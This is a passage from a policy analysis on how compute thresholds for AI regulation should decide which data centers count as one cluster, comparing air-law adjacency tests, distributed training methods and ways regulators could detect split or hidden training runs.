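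Scher and colleagues set their threshold at 16 H100s, which is far too low for satellites to detect. They expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find, but think those below 100 could be quite difficult. They would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians and mandatory reports.

### Capacity against the size of a training run

A rule that counts the total operations in a training run doesn't need to define a cluster, because the total is the same wherever the chips are and whoever owns them. According to Rahman, California's law on frontier AI applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The 2023 US order required reports on runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

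Rules often combine the two kinds of threshold. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set a limit on training runs and three of those also limit capacity. Dividing the run threshold by the capacity threshold gives the time that a cluster exactly at the capacity limit would need to reach the run limit:

time = total FLOP ÷ FLOP per second

| Rule | Capacity limit (FLOP/s) | Run limit (FLOP) | Time at full speed |
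|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | 10²⁰ | 10²⁶ | 12 days |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁰ | 10²⁷ | 116 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ | 3.2 years |
| MIRI draft | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 10²⁴ | 2 years |

The two proposals in the middle rows are by Anthony Aguirre and by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The table uses the limits above which the proposals would prohibit the activity. Both also set limits a hundred times lower, above which developers would need a license.

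How well a capacity threshold works depends partly on how long a cluster below it would take to finish a regulated run. Under the 2023 order, a cluster with a tenth of the reportable capacity could finish a reportable run in about four months, so Commerce could not have relied on cluster reports to reveal a run that a company kept quiet. The capacity limit in the MIRI draft is meant as a backstop. The draft calculates that 16 H100s running at half their 8-bit speed would reach the monitored level of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴.

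That backstop fails if many clusters can work together. Twenty-four sets of chips, each just below the limit, would need about a month to perform 10²⁴ FLOP if the distance between them didn't slow them down. The MIRI definition therefore has to be so broad, while the 2023 order could limit its definition to a single data center. For similar reasons, Rahman recommends that rules on training runs be paired with mandatory registration of clusters above a set speed or amount of memory.

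Run thresholds are also hard to measure against, because chips perform operations in different number formats and a multiplication followed by an addition can count as one operation or two. Commerce chose to count it as two. Under the MIRI draft, a run's total would be its actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a run of 6 × 10²³ operations on 32-bit numbers would count as 1.2 × 10²⁴ and be banned.

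A run threshold removes the dispute over which buildings count together, but regulators still have to decide which computations make up one run. The MIRI draft covers initial training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for good settings, and sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for training a model further after its initial training. If a developer improves an old model with 9 × 10²² FLOP in March and another 9 × 10²² in June, each run is below the limit but together they exceed it. The draft's definitions leave open whether to add them. Air regulators face the same difficulty with a power plant built in phases, and they decide it by asking whether the phases are substantially related.

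According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU's AI Act and the 2023 US order both relied on compute figures that companies reported themselves, with no independent technical check. Regulators also could not verify that companies had disclosed every relevant run. Air regulators have a similar problem with annual emissions caps in tons.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre proposes that chips report how much computation they perform, both to their custodian and directly to an international agency. The agency could lower the limit as algorithms improve. This would make a run threshold much easier to check, but the chips would need secure built-in meters. Scher and colleagues think ideal versions of such on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop. Until then, a regulator who doubts a company's reported total can check it only against the company's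 chips and how long they ran, which again requires knowing which chips to count.

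## Linked data centers under each reading: a worked example

Counting distant data centers together makes sense only if a company can use them together. Engineers can now train one model on chips hundreds of miles apart, either by laying very fast fiber between the sites or by changing the training method so that the sites rarely exchange data. A regulator can find fast fiber more easily than an altered training method, so the choice between them affects which reading of "adjacent" could work for computing power.

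### Why distance slows training

The usual way to spread training over many chips is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of text. It then calculates a gradient, a list of numbers used to adjust each of the model's parameters (the internal values that training sets). The groups average their gradients, make the same adjustment to every copy, and begin the next step. No group can finish a step until the average arrives, so one slow link delays them all.

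A model with 10¹² parameters produces 10¹² numbers at each exchange. At 16 bits per number, over a link of 100 Gbit/s, that takes:

10¹² × 16 bits = 16 terabits

16 terabits ÷ 100 Gbit/s = 160 seconds

In the scenario in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the chips need about five seconds to compute one step. If the sites exchanged gradients over this link after every step, the chips would then wait 160 seconds and be idle 97 percent of the time.

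### Fast fiber between large campuses

NVIDIA has measured how much distance slows training when the link is fast. It trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips in a Chicago data center, then repeated the run with half the chips in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away, with a round-trip signal time of 21 milliseconds. The split run kept more than 96 percent of the single-site speed, and the chips worked at 49 percent of their theoretical maximum instead of 51 percent. Each site combined its own gradients first to reduce traffic on the long link, then sent the combined set in pieces while the chips kept computing. NVIDIA does not give the speed of the link, and 3,072 chips is a small cluster by current standards, so a regulator can learn little from the test about how much fiber a much larger run would need.

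Google also trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighboring data center buildings, according to Epoch AI. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, it trained the first Gemini model across multiple data centers, but it is unclear how many there were or how far apart. In Google's method, according to *Multicluster training*, each "superpod" (a large block of Google's own chips) holds one copy of the model, and the superpods exchange gradients. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* names Google's campuses in Ohio and in Iowa and Nebraska as candidates for a link that would let one training run draw on several gigawatts.

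Microsoft built its Fairwater data centers to work together. The Atlanta site opened in October 2025, and a dedicated fiber network connects it to a site in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, general manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Microsoft says the sites are far apart because of where land and power are available. Scott Guthrie, who runs its cloud business, has said the network can carry up to 400 terabits, presumably per second, according to *Multicluster training*. If one job had all that capacity, a 16-terabit exchange would take 0.04 seconds. But Microsoft's announcements give no measurements of a run split between the two sites, so they are better evidence of what the company intends than of how well the sites work together.

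The scenario with five-second steps is far larger than anything in operation. Epoch AI imagined a 10-gigawatt run training a 72-trillion-parameter model across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fiber. It wanted each exchange to take under a quarter of a second, or 5 percent of a step. Light needs about 5 microseconds per kilometer of fiber, so the distance adds only 24 milliseconds. The rest of the exchange time depends on the capacity of the links, and Epoch AI calculated that neighboring sites would need links of 6,000 terabits per second. The whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

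Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get enough electricity. A split run has more points of failure and needs permits in several places. But utilities are more willing to sign smaller contracts, and requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months. A company may therefore have an ordinary business reason to build four medium-sized sites instead of one large one, even if this also keeps each site below a threshold.

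### Low-communication training

A company without such fiber can make the sites exchange data less often. Low-communication training covers a family of methods that do this, most of them based on DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone on its own data for H steps.
2. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result, called an outer gradient, sums up everything the site changed during the round.
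3. The sites average their outer gradients and use the average to update the starting parameters.
4. Every site takes the updated model as its new starting copy.

With M sites, the average is

Δ = (1/M) × the sum over all sites of (starting parameters − that site's new parameters)

An outer gradient is as large as an ordinary one, but the sites send it only once every H steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. The table applies this to the model with 10¹² parameters, a 100 Gbit/s link and five-second steps, assuming the chips wait during each exchange. The last column assumes the sites compress each number from 16 bits to 4, which cuts the exchange from 160 seconds to 40.

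| Steps between exchanges | Seconds of computing per round | Share of time computing, at 16 bits | Share of time computing, at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 30 | 150 | 48% | 79% |
| 100 | 500 | 76% | 93% |
| 500 | 2,500 | 94% | 98% |

The sites can also keep training while they exchange updates, as in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025), where they send each update in fragments and compress the numbers to 4 bits. In the researchers' simulation of models with 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, chips spent 95 percent of their time computing with links of 1 to 5 Gbit/s. Ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbit/s to do as well. The researchers also trained real models to check quality, but those had at most 4 billion parameters.

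When the copies train separately for many steps, they drift apart, which can make the final model worse. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured this effect with 30 steps between exchanges. They compared the models' loss, a measure of prediction error, with that of models trained by ordinary data parallelism. At 35 million parameters, loss was 2.0 percent higher with four copies and 3.9 percent higher with eight. At 2.4 billion parameters, it was only 0.3 and 1.1 percent higher, and with two copies it was slightly lower. They then trained models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, and DiLoCo did better than data parallelism with less than a hundredth of the communication.

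Making up a small difference in loss can take a lot of extra computation. In Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the reviewer interprets the same measurements to mean that going from one copy to eight wastes about a third of the computation, so the developer needs 1.5 times as much to get an equally good model. If the penalty grows evenly with each doubling, training with four copies would take about 1.3 times as much.

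In April 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reported that a Google team had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across data centers in four US regions, over real links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization. Models trained with the method averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, against 64.4 percent for conventional training.

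This version also drops the requirement that the sites stay synchronized. A central program collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, and the others catch up later. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, tested whether groups could join and leave partway through by training a 2-billion-parameter model on four groups and raising the number to sixteen for half of the computation. The run took 62 percent as long as one with four groups throughout, close to the best possible, and the model's quality held up. A distant site's chips can therefore join a training run for part of the day, which makes it harder to decide whether the site belongs to the cluster.

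Some of the earlier objections to DiLoCo now look weaker. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes DiLoCo's exchanges as bandwidth-intensive and easily disrupted by slow or failed machines, but the central program in the April 2026 version does not wait for every machine. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) pointed out that researchers had mostly compared loss and seldom tested DiLoCo-trained models after fine-tuning. The Google team reports that its method did not harm later stages of training, though it compared the method with ordinary training only on models of up to 9 billion parameters.

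The main uncertainty is whether DiLoCo-type methods work at larger scale. The largest published run, according to Rahman, trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters using 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 200 times less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), the methods improve as models grow, but nobody has published a test near a trillion parameters. Epoch AI's review concludes that training over the internet is probably feasible at the largest scale but unlikely to reach it this decade, because small developers can't gather enough chips. A company that already owns several large data centers doesn't face that obstacle.

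Reinforcement learning needs even less communication. Distant chips can produce answers with a copy of the model that is a few updates old, and only the training site needs the latest version. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 separate machines this way to improve a 32-billion-parameter model, according to the same review.

### Four sites and one threshold

Suppose a rule imposes duties on any cluster above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the level in the 2023 US order. One operator has four sites, each with 40,000 H100-equivalents, or 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Sites 1, 2 and 3 stand in a line with 0.2 miles between neighbors, so site 1 is 0.4 miles from site 3. Site 4 is 400 miles away and connected to the others by dedicated fiber. The sites share an operator and all train AI models, so common control and industrial grouping are not in dispute and only location matters.

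| How the rule counts | Sites counted together | Combined FLOP/s | Above 10²⁰? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each site alone | None | 4 × 10¹⁹ | No |
| Pairs within a quarter mile | 1 and 2, or 2 and 3 | 8 × 10¹⁹ | No |
| Chains of such pairs | 1, 2 and 3 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | Yes |
| Sites that work together, at any distance | All four | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | Yes |

The quarter-mile row uses the distance in EPA's oil and gas rule. Site 2 is close enough to both neighbors, but the two outer sites are too far from each other. The regulator could group site 2 with either neighbor, and the total would be 8 × 10¹⁹ either way.

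That rule also requires shared equipment, and EPA measures distance from the site that has it. Suppose the three sites share one set of network switches. If the switches are at site 2, the other two sites are both within a quarter mile of them, and all three count together without chaining. If the switches are at site 1, site 3 is too far away to count. The operator could lower the total from 1.2 × 10²⁰ to 8 × 10¹⁹ by putting the switches at site 1 instead of site 2, although the same chips would still be on the same network.

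EPA's 2019 guidance for other industries sets no fixed distance. An official would probably consider three sites in a line, 0.2 miles apart, to be neighboring and count them together. Site 4 is too far away to be considered nearby. EPA's older functional letters come closest to the last row of the table, but the longest distance in them was 35 to 40 miles, about a tenth of the distance to site 4. An official following those letters would have to treat the fiber as equivalent to a pipeline and ignore the mileage.

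The number format changes these results as much as the location test does. Because an H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, a rule that counts 8-bit operations would give each of the four sites 8 × 10¹⁹. Each site would still be below the threshold alone, but any neighboring pair would total 1.6 × 10²⁰ and exceed it. The operator would then have duties whether or not the rule allows chains, though allowing them would still determine how many sites those duties cover.

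Coverage also depends on the size of each site. At 16 bits, the threshold equals 100,000 H100-equivalents, so a rule that counts n equal sites together covers them only if each has more than 100,000 ÷ n. That is 50,000 for a pair, about 33,000 for the three neighbors and 25,000 for all four. A site with more than 100,000 exceeds the threshold alone, so it is covered under every reading. The Fairwater site in Atlanta already exceeds it alone. Epoch AI estimates the site's useful output at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, assuming that the chips achieve 30 percent of their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, so its peak would be about 10²¹ FLOP/s, ten times the threshold.

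### How much faster the four sites are together

Chips never reach their theoretical speed in training. At 35 percent utilization, one of the four sites needs

10²⁶ ÷ (0.35 × 4 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 7.1 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 83 days

to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of run that the 2023 order required companies to report. Two sites need about 41 days, three need 28, and all four need 21. The 35 percent is an assumption between Epoch AI's 30 percent and the 49 to 51 percent that NVIDIA measured. At 30 percent one site would take 96 days, and at 50 percent it would take 58.

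A site below the capacity threshold can thus complete a reportable run in less than three months. If all four sites were counted together, the regulator would learn of an operator that can complete one in three weeks, but not of an operator with a single site, which can still complete one in less than three months. Only a rule on the run itself, or a lower capacity threshold, would cover that operator.

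Links also don't increase the total amount of computing. Four unconnected sites could each complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 83 days, and four connected sites could complete the same four runs one after another in the same total time. The connection matters if the regulator is concerned about one very large model or a very fast run. In 100 days, one site can put about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP into a single model, while four linked sites can put in about 4.8 × 10²⁶.

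If the four sites each trained a separate copy of the model with a low-communication method, they would lose part of that advantage. With the penalty of 1.3, they would need about 27 days to match a model that a single cluster trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The penalty might be smaller in practice, because fast local cables could let sites 1, 2 and 3 share one copy, leaving only two copies to reconcile.

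With ordinary data parallelism, the link to site 4 would have to be much faster. Training a model with 10¹² parameters in five-second steps would require about 65 terabits per second to keep each exchange under a quarter of a second, or 3.2 terabits per second if the chips could compute during the whole exchange. The fiber would be affordable, since installing 400 miles of it would cost about $38 million at Epoch AI's prices, compared with roughly $1.9 billion to build four 40-megawatt data centers, excluding chips.

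### Changing the facts

The next table changes one fact at a time and lists the sites that would count as one cluster above the threshold. The fast-links column uses the 300 Gbit/s limit from the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal and assumes that local cables between sites 1, 2 and 3 exceed it.

| Facts | Near, counting chains | Joined by fast links | Working on one job |
|---|---|---|---|
| One job on all four sites, over fast fiber | 1, 2 and 3 | All four | All four |
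| Same fiber, but a different job at each site | 1, 2 and 3 | All four | None |
| One job, with a 290 Gbit/s link to site 4 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | All four |
| One job, with site 4 rented from another firm | 1, 2 and 3 | All four, unless the rule requires one owner or operator | All four, if the rule looks at who controls the workload |

The physical reading gives the same count in every row. An operator can't change the count by reassigning work, slowing a link or signing a lease. This helps the regulator, but the count stays the same even when one of these changes determines whether the chips can train one model.

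**A shared network with separate jobs.** A fast network between data centers is weak evidence that they are working on the same job. In Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), Guthrie explains that the company's AI network also reaches older supercomputers and its wider cloud, and lets Microsoft assign many kinds of work to whichever site has room. A rule that counted everything on such a network together could treat a large part of one company's cloud as a single cluster.

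A rule that looked only at actual work would have the opposite problem, because the operator could merge the four jobs into one after an inspection. Since Google's researchers have shown that groups of chips can join a run partway through, a regulator would need to know the largest number of chips that worked on one job at any time during the reporting period. The operator's scheduling records would show this. An outside inspector who could only measure traffic on the fiber might not be able to tell exchanges of model updates from ordinary data copying.

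The regulator could instead count all four sites together unless the operator accepted a binding limit on joint training and kept records to prove compliance, much as a plant accepts a cap on its emissions.

**A link just below the limit.** A 290 Gbit/s link would carry the 16-terabit update in 55 seconds. If the sites exchanged updates every 100 steps, each exchange would take about a ninth as long as the computing between exchanges, and the sites could keep training while it ran. The operator would lose almost nothing by staying below 300 Gbit/s, and site 4 would no longer be counted.

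Lowering the limit would not help much. The Google team's 12-billion-parameter run needed only 2 to 5 Gbit/s, while Epoch AI takes 10 Gbit/s as the speed of a business internet connection. A limit low enough to include every link that could support low-communication training would also include many pairs of unrelated data centers with ordinary internet access. For conventional training, which needs hundreds of gigabits per second or more, a speed limit still separates clusters that can share a job from those that can't.

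If the operator rents site 4 from another firm that owns and runs it, a rule based on control of the hardware leaves that site out of the operator's total. The rule still covers the operator if it counts sites 1, 2 and 3 as a chain, since those three exceed the threshold without site 4. If the operator rents both sites 3 and 4, however, its own sites total only 8 × 10¹⁹, which is below the threshold, even though the job uses 1.6 × 10²⁰.

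*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* uses the term "compute structuring" for dividing one run among several cloud providers so that each provider's share stays below the reporting threshold. The name comes from the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid anti-money-laundering reports. To catch this, a regulator would need the developer to report the run's total compute, or every provider to report on its large customers.

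### Whom each reading catches wrongly and whom it misses

This example assumes the threshold exists to identify operators who can put more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s into training one model. Under that assumption, a reading wrongly covers an operator if it adds up chips that can't work together, and wrongly exempts one if it leaves out chips that can.

Counting each site separately would almost never cover an operator wrongly, because chips on one site can usually share a network. But it would miss the operator in the example and anyone else who splits a large cluster among buildings that the rule treats as separate sites. Google used neighboring buildings to train Gemini 2.5, which suggests that this is an ordinary way to train, so the rule would miss companies that weren't trying to avoid it.

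A quarter-mile limit still misses the three neighboring sites, although short local cables could make them work almost as one. If the rule doesn't require shared equipment, it also catches a company with two neighboring buildings of 60,000 chips each that have no fast connection between them. Requiring shared equipment would help only if the rule specified network equipment, because two data centers can't exchange model updates through a shared cooling plant or electrical substation.

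Allowing chains fixes the error with the three neighbors, but it can also combine buildings spread over a long distance. Ten buildings of 11,000 chips each, spaced 0.2 miles apart, would form a chain 1.8 miles long with 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A company that rents each building to a different customer would be above the threshold, although no customer could use more than a tenth of the total computing power. Like every reading based on distance, this one also misses site 4.

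A functional reading based on fast links correctly includes site 4 when the operator uses ordinary data parallelism. It wrongly includes cloud companies whose sites share a network but whose chips couldn't all be taken off their current work, and it misses sites that train together using low-communication methods. It is still useful for the largest operators, because they have a strong reason to build fast links. Epoch AI considers large data centers joined by dedicated fiber easy for governments to track, and laying the fiber requires permits and construction that leave records.

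A functional reading based on the shared job matches the threshold's purpose most closely, but the regulator can apply it only with access to the operator's records. It misses an operator who hides a joint run, and one who could start a joint run at any time but hasn't. Without a common-control requirement, it would also cover small participants in volunteer networks. A university that lent 16 chips to a network of more than 100,000 chips would belong to a covered cluster, though it would supply less than 0.02 percent of the computing power and control none of the rest.

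The difficulty grows as sites get smaller. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centers of 5,000 each. Together they reach the threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but each has only a twentieth of that, and the regulator would have to monitor all of them to find out whether they were working together. Rahman's simulation suggests that a determined developer could spread large runs across many sites that are each below a reporting threshold, at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the run.

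One response is to lower the threshold until single sites exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten list Aguirre's proposal as requiring a license above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is about 1,000 H100s. Each of the four sites has forty times that capacity and would need a license on its own, as would each of the 20 smaller ones. The regulator would not have to decide whether any of them were adjacent, but it would have to license many more operators, most of whom could never train a 10²⁶ FLOP model quickly on their own chips. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters makes tracking harder and more intrusive. Capping the memory of those clusters instead might be enough, since a copy of a large model has to fit in memory. *The Closing Window* also considers asking internet providers to look for traffic that resembles distributed training, but says competent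 operators could probably disguise it.

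## Whether the air-law test is a good model for compute

Nobody seems to have argued in print that compute rules should copy the single-source test. Writers on split training runs, such as Seferis and Fist in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2026), compare them to the splitting of bank transactions. That comparison depends on motive, but companies often build several medium-sized data centers because they can't get enough electricity in one place. An air regulator treats units that meet the three requirements as one source, whatever the company's reason for putting them on two plots, so air law is a better starting point for splits that nobody meant as evasion.

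The argument for copying the test has five premises:

1. Air law and compute rules both attach duties to a total that an operator can divide.
2. The site is the right unit to count.
3. A regulator can see the facts on which the test depends.
4. Regulators can afford to decide hard cases one at a time.
5. *Summit Petroleum* shows that a regulator who counts by function instead of nearness will fail.

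If all five are true, a compute rule should add up the chips at neighboring data centers under common control and ignore whether distant ones share a workload.

### A total that can be divided

Thresholds work the same way for tons and chips, but a developer can also divide a training run over time. Potential to emit treats every unit as running all year, so a company gains nothing by running two units in turn. A developer, however, can train a model on one cluster, save it, and continue on another. Five stages of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP add up to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ even though each stage is well below it. The clusters need no cable between them, because a saved model with 10¹² parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per number and fits on a portable hard drive.

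If several clusters take turns training one model, a test based on proximity or fast links would not count them as one. A rule on training runs can still cover them by adding up all the operations that went into the model. Under a rule on clusters, counting them separately matters little, because five equal clusters working in turn are no faster than one working throughout.

The two systems differ more in the consequences of a mistake. If a regulator wrongly treats one power plant as two minor sources, each half still needs a permit, and the extra pollution is roughly proportional to the error. A training threshold, by contrast, can fail completely. According to *The Closing Window*, it works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. A developer who trains a dangerous model on clusters that no rule covers defeats the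 rule's purpose. A compute rule could reduce this risk by also copying the minor-source permit, with a light registration duty for clusters well below the main threshold.

### The site as the unit

The most serious objection to the analogy is that an AI model's capability doesn't depend on where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls it naive to discuss compute one data center at a time, because developers can pool chips that are far apart. Pollution is more local, but *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) reports a pollution hotspot that crossed a state line, so even in air law nearness is only an approximate guide to who bears the harm.

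Mueller, as cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, takes the objection further. He argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it as a general capability would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure. Whether he is right in practice depends on how small a developer would have to make each site. Rahman simulated a developer who keeps every site at or below the computing power of 16 H100s, which is the limit in the MIRI draft treaty. The sites are connected at 100 Mbit/s, and the developer has up to two years.

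| Threshold the run passes (FLOP) | Sites needed | Cost of the hardware | Single-cluster run that gives an equally good model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

At 10²⁴ FLOP, Mueller's objection is very strong, since two rooms of chips are enough. At 10²⁶, the developer would have to hide about 75,000 chips at 4,706 addresses, and the resulting model would be no better than one trained on a single large cluster with a fifth of the computation. The last row is also the least certain, because Rahman fitted the simulation to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters. But the loss of efficiency comes from the small size of the sites. Under a threshold of 100,000 H100s, a developer could put 40,000 on each of four sites, as in the worked example,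 and lose little efficiency by splitting. The site therefore works less well as a boundary as the cluster threshold rises.

The site is a sensible unit for duties of physical security and inspection, because inspectors visit an address and protection against theft consists largely of locks, guards and access lists for particular rooms. Some of the infrastructure is also local. A power connection serves one campus, and the cables that carry the fastest traffic run inside buildings or between neighboring ones. But the site is a poor unit for a duty to test a model, since the model may have been trained on chips at four sites and can run at a fifth.

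### What a regulator can see

Air regulators begin with facts that are easy to check. Land records show who owns two plots and how far apart they are. Outsiders can also measure some of the pollution, and *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) does so by satellite, but there is no similar public evidence of the workloads that data centers run.

Common control often depends on private contracts in air law too, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. Outsiders may also soon learn less about data centers' permits. S&P Global reports that EPA is finalizing a rule to drop the federal requirement that states give notice and hold hearings before issuing minor-source permits, which data centers and their power suppliers often rely on.

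The closest equivalent to a land register for compute would be a register of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that every high-performance AI chip enter a central database when it leaves the factory. The database would record the chip's owner, transfers, location and declared purpose. Manufacturers make millions of these chips a year, and a chip is far easier to move than a power plant, so the proposal adds routine audits by outside firms. Without such checks, it warns, the system could become "symbolic". Even an accurate register would establish only who owns the chips and where they are, since the recorded purpose would be whatever the owner declared.

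Researchers have begun to test whether they can check that word by measuring electricity use. When many chips train a model together, they compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that tracks this cycle, even as its speed drifts, in simulated readings from a meter on a data center's supply. With only two readings a second, the program detected at least 96 percent of training runs in five-minute observations, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

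They then tried eight ways of hiding the cycle. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded, and its most effective form hid training in 73 percent of the five-minute observations. Over a full day, the program still caught 87 percent of those runs. In small training experiments, the operator needed 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same quality. These results are promising, but the power traces are synthetic. Another limitation is that the program detects a regular cycle, which other work can also produce, such as large batches of ordinary requests to a finished model.

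Measurements on real chips are more precise, but they cover one chip at a time. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), a current probe on one Nvidia H200 distinguished training from serving users and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses the chip's own sensors instead, which adds no overhead, though an operator could fake the readings. Such classifiers do worse against disguises they were not trained on. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports one case in which detection fell to 43 percent.

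Kimpson's method needs no examples of cheating. The inspector first records the chip's current during the declared work, then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. In the test, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The method is vulnerable to contamination of that first recording. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of data that set the alarm level, the monitor missed all of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

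None of these experiments tests whether two data centers are training the same model, which is what a functional reading of "adjacent" requires. A power meter could expose an operator who falsely says that a distant site only serves users, but not one who admits that both sites are training and falsely claims that the models are different. If the sites exchange results after every training step, their power use should cycle at the same rate, and a regulator could look for that. Low-communication training removes most of this evidence. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* reports a run over the internet in which the machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes.

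The best evidence of a joint run is therefore in company records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) says it is relatively straightforward for a cloud provider to notice a run spread over its own data centers, since the provider can see all of them. To notice a run spread among several providers, the providers would have to share data about their customers, which raises problems of commercial secrecy and possibly of competition law. Premise 3 is true of chips, owners, locations and cables, but it holds for shared workloads only if the law gives the regulator access to the records.

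### The cost of deciding case by case

EPA's index of determinations has 56 entries, little more than one a year. State agencies decide many cases without writing to EPA, so the index understates how much work case-by-case judgment takes.

AI companies build data centers and train models much faster than air regulators have decided hard cases. Summit Petroleum waited almost five years for its first determination, but one site in the worked example could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under three months, so even a four-month ruling could come after the model was finished. Air regulators also face political pressure to hurry. In May 2026 EPA proposed to change a key definition in its construction-permit rules so that companies could build AI data centers sooner, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026). A compute regulator would probably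 face the same pressure.

EPA's changing interpretations of "adjacent" and "control" added to the burden, because companies have reason to ask for old decisions to be reopened after each change. In February 2020, for example, EPA responded to Eastman Chemical's request to reconsider earlier determinations about three chemical companies in light of the Meadowbrook letter. Under a compute rule, a determination could also go out of date without any change in the law, because an operator can reassign its chips overnight, whereas a factory stays where it is.

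The best reply is that a compute regulator would have far fewer companies to deal with. The Commerce Department estimated that at most 15 companies would exceed its proposed thresholds, while thousands of plants need air permits. The workload still depends on what the regulator must decide. A company with 20 data centers has 190 pairs of sites, and judging whether each pair works together would be slow. Asking the company once to list all the sites that took part in each large run would be much quicker. The rule could also put the burden of delay on the company by counting its sites together until it shows that they are separate, as EPA's Kansas City office did in 1995 for companies located on another company's land.

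Case-by-case judgment is workable at a high threshold but becomes less so as the threshold falls. At 1,000 H100s, the regulator would be dealing with many more companies, most of them with small legal departments and no plans to build a very large model. A threshold that low needs rules that companies can apply without asking the regulator.

### What *Summit* shows about function

EPA tried for years to count functional ties when deciding whether sites are "adjacent", and lost. Supporters of a compute rule based purely on distance can cite that defeat, but the Sixth Circuit only interpreted one undefined word, so a drafter who writes a functional test into a new rule doesn't face the same objection. EPA's 2016 rule for oil and gas and the MIRI draft both contain such a test.

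The history of EPA's letters is a better argument against a functional test than the ruling is. According to Bumpers and Williams, EPA indicated in 1980 that activities twenty miles apart were probably too distant to be one source. In 1997 it treated two sites 21.5 miles apart at the Great Salt Lake as one source. A compute rule that required only that sites be "functionally related" could drift in the same way, until a shared payroll system or backup service was enough to count them as one.

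A drafter can prevent the problem in *Summit* by specifying which link between sites matters. For example, two sites could count together if their chips contributed to training the same model within the same twelve months. Payroll, backups and ordinary cloud services would then be irrelevant. An official would only have to establish whether the chips contributed to the same model in that period, but this is hard to observe from outside.

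### Three ways to write the rule

A drafter could set a fixed distance, as EPA did for oil and gas. They could instead define a functional test and back it with a general anti-avoidance clause, or add up everything under one controller, wherever it is.

A fixed-distance test is the easiest to apply, since a company can tell from a map, before it builds, whether its sites fall within the distance. It is also the easiest to evade, because a company that can link its data centers by fiber has far more choice of location than an oil producer. It is useful mainly as a presumption, so that the regulator doesn't have to examine sites that are obviously close together.

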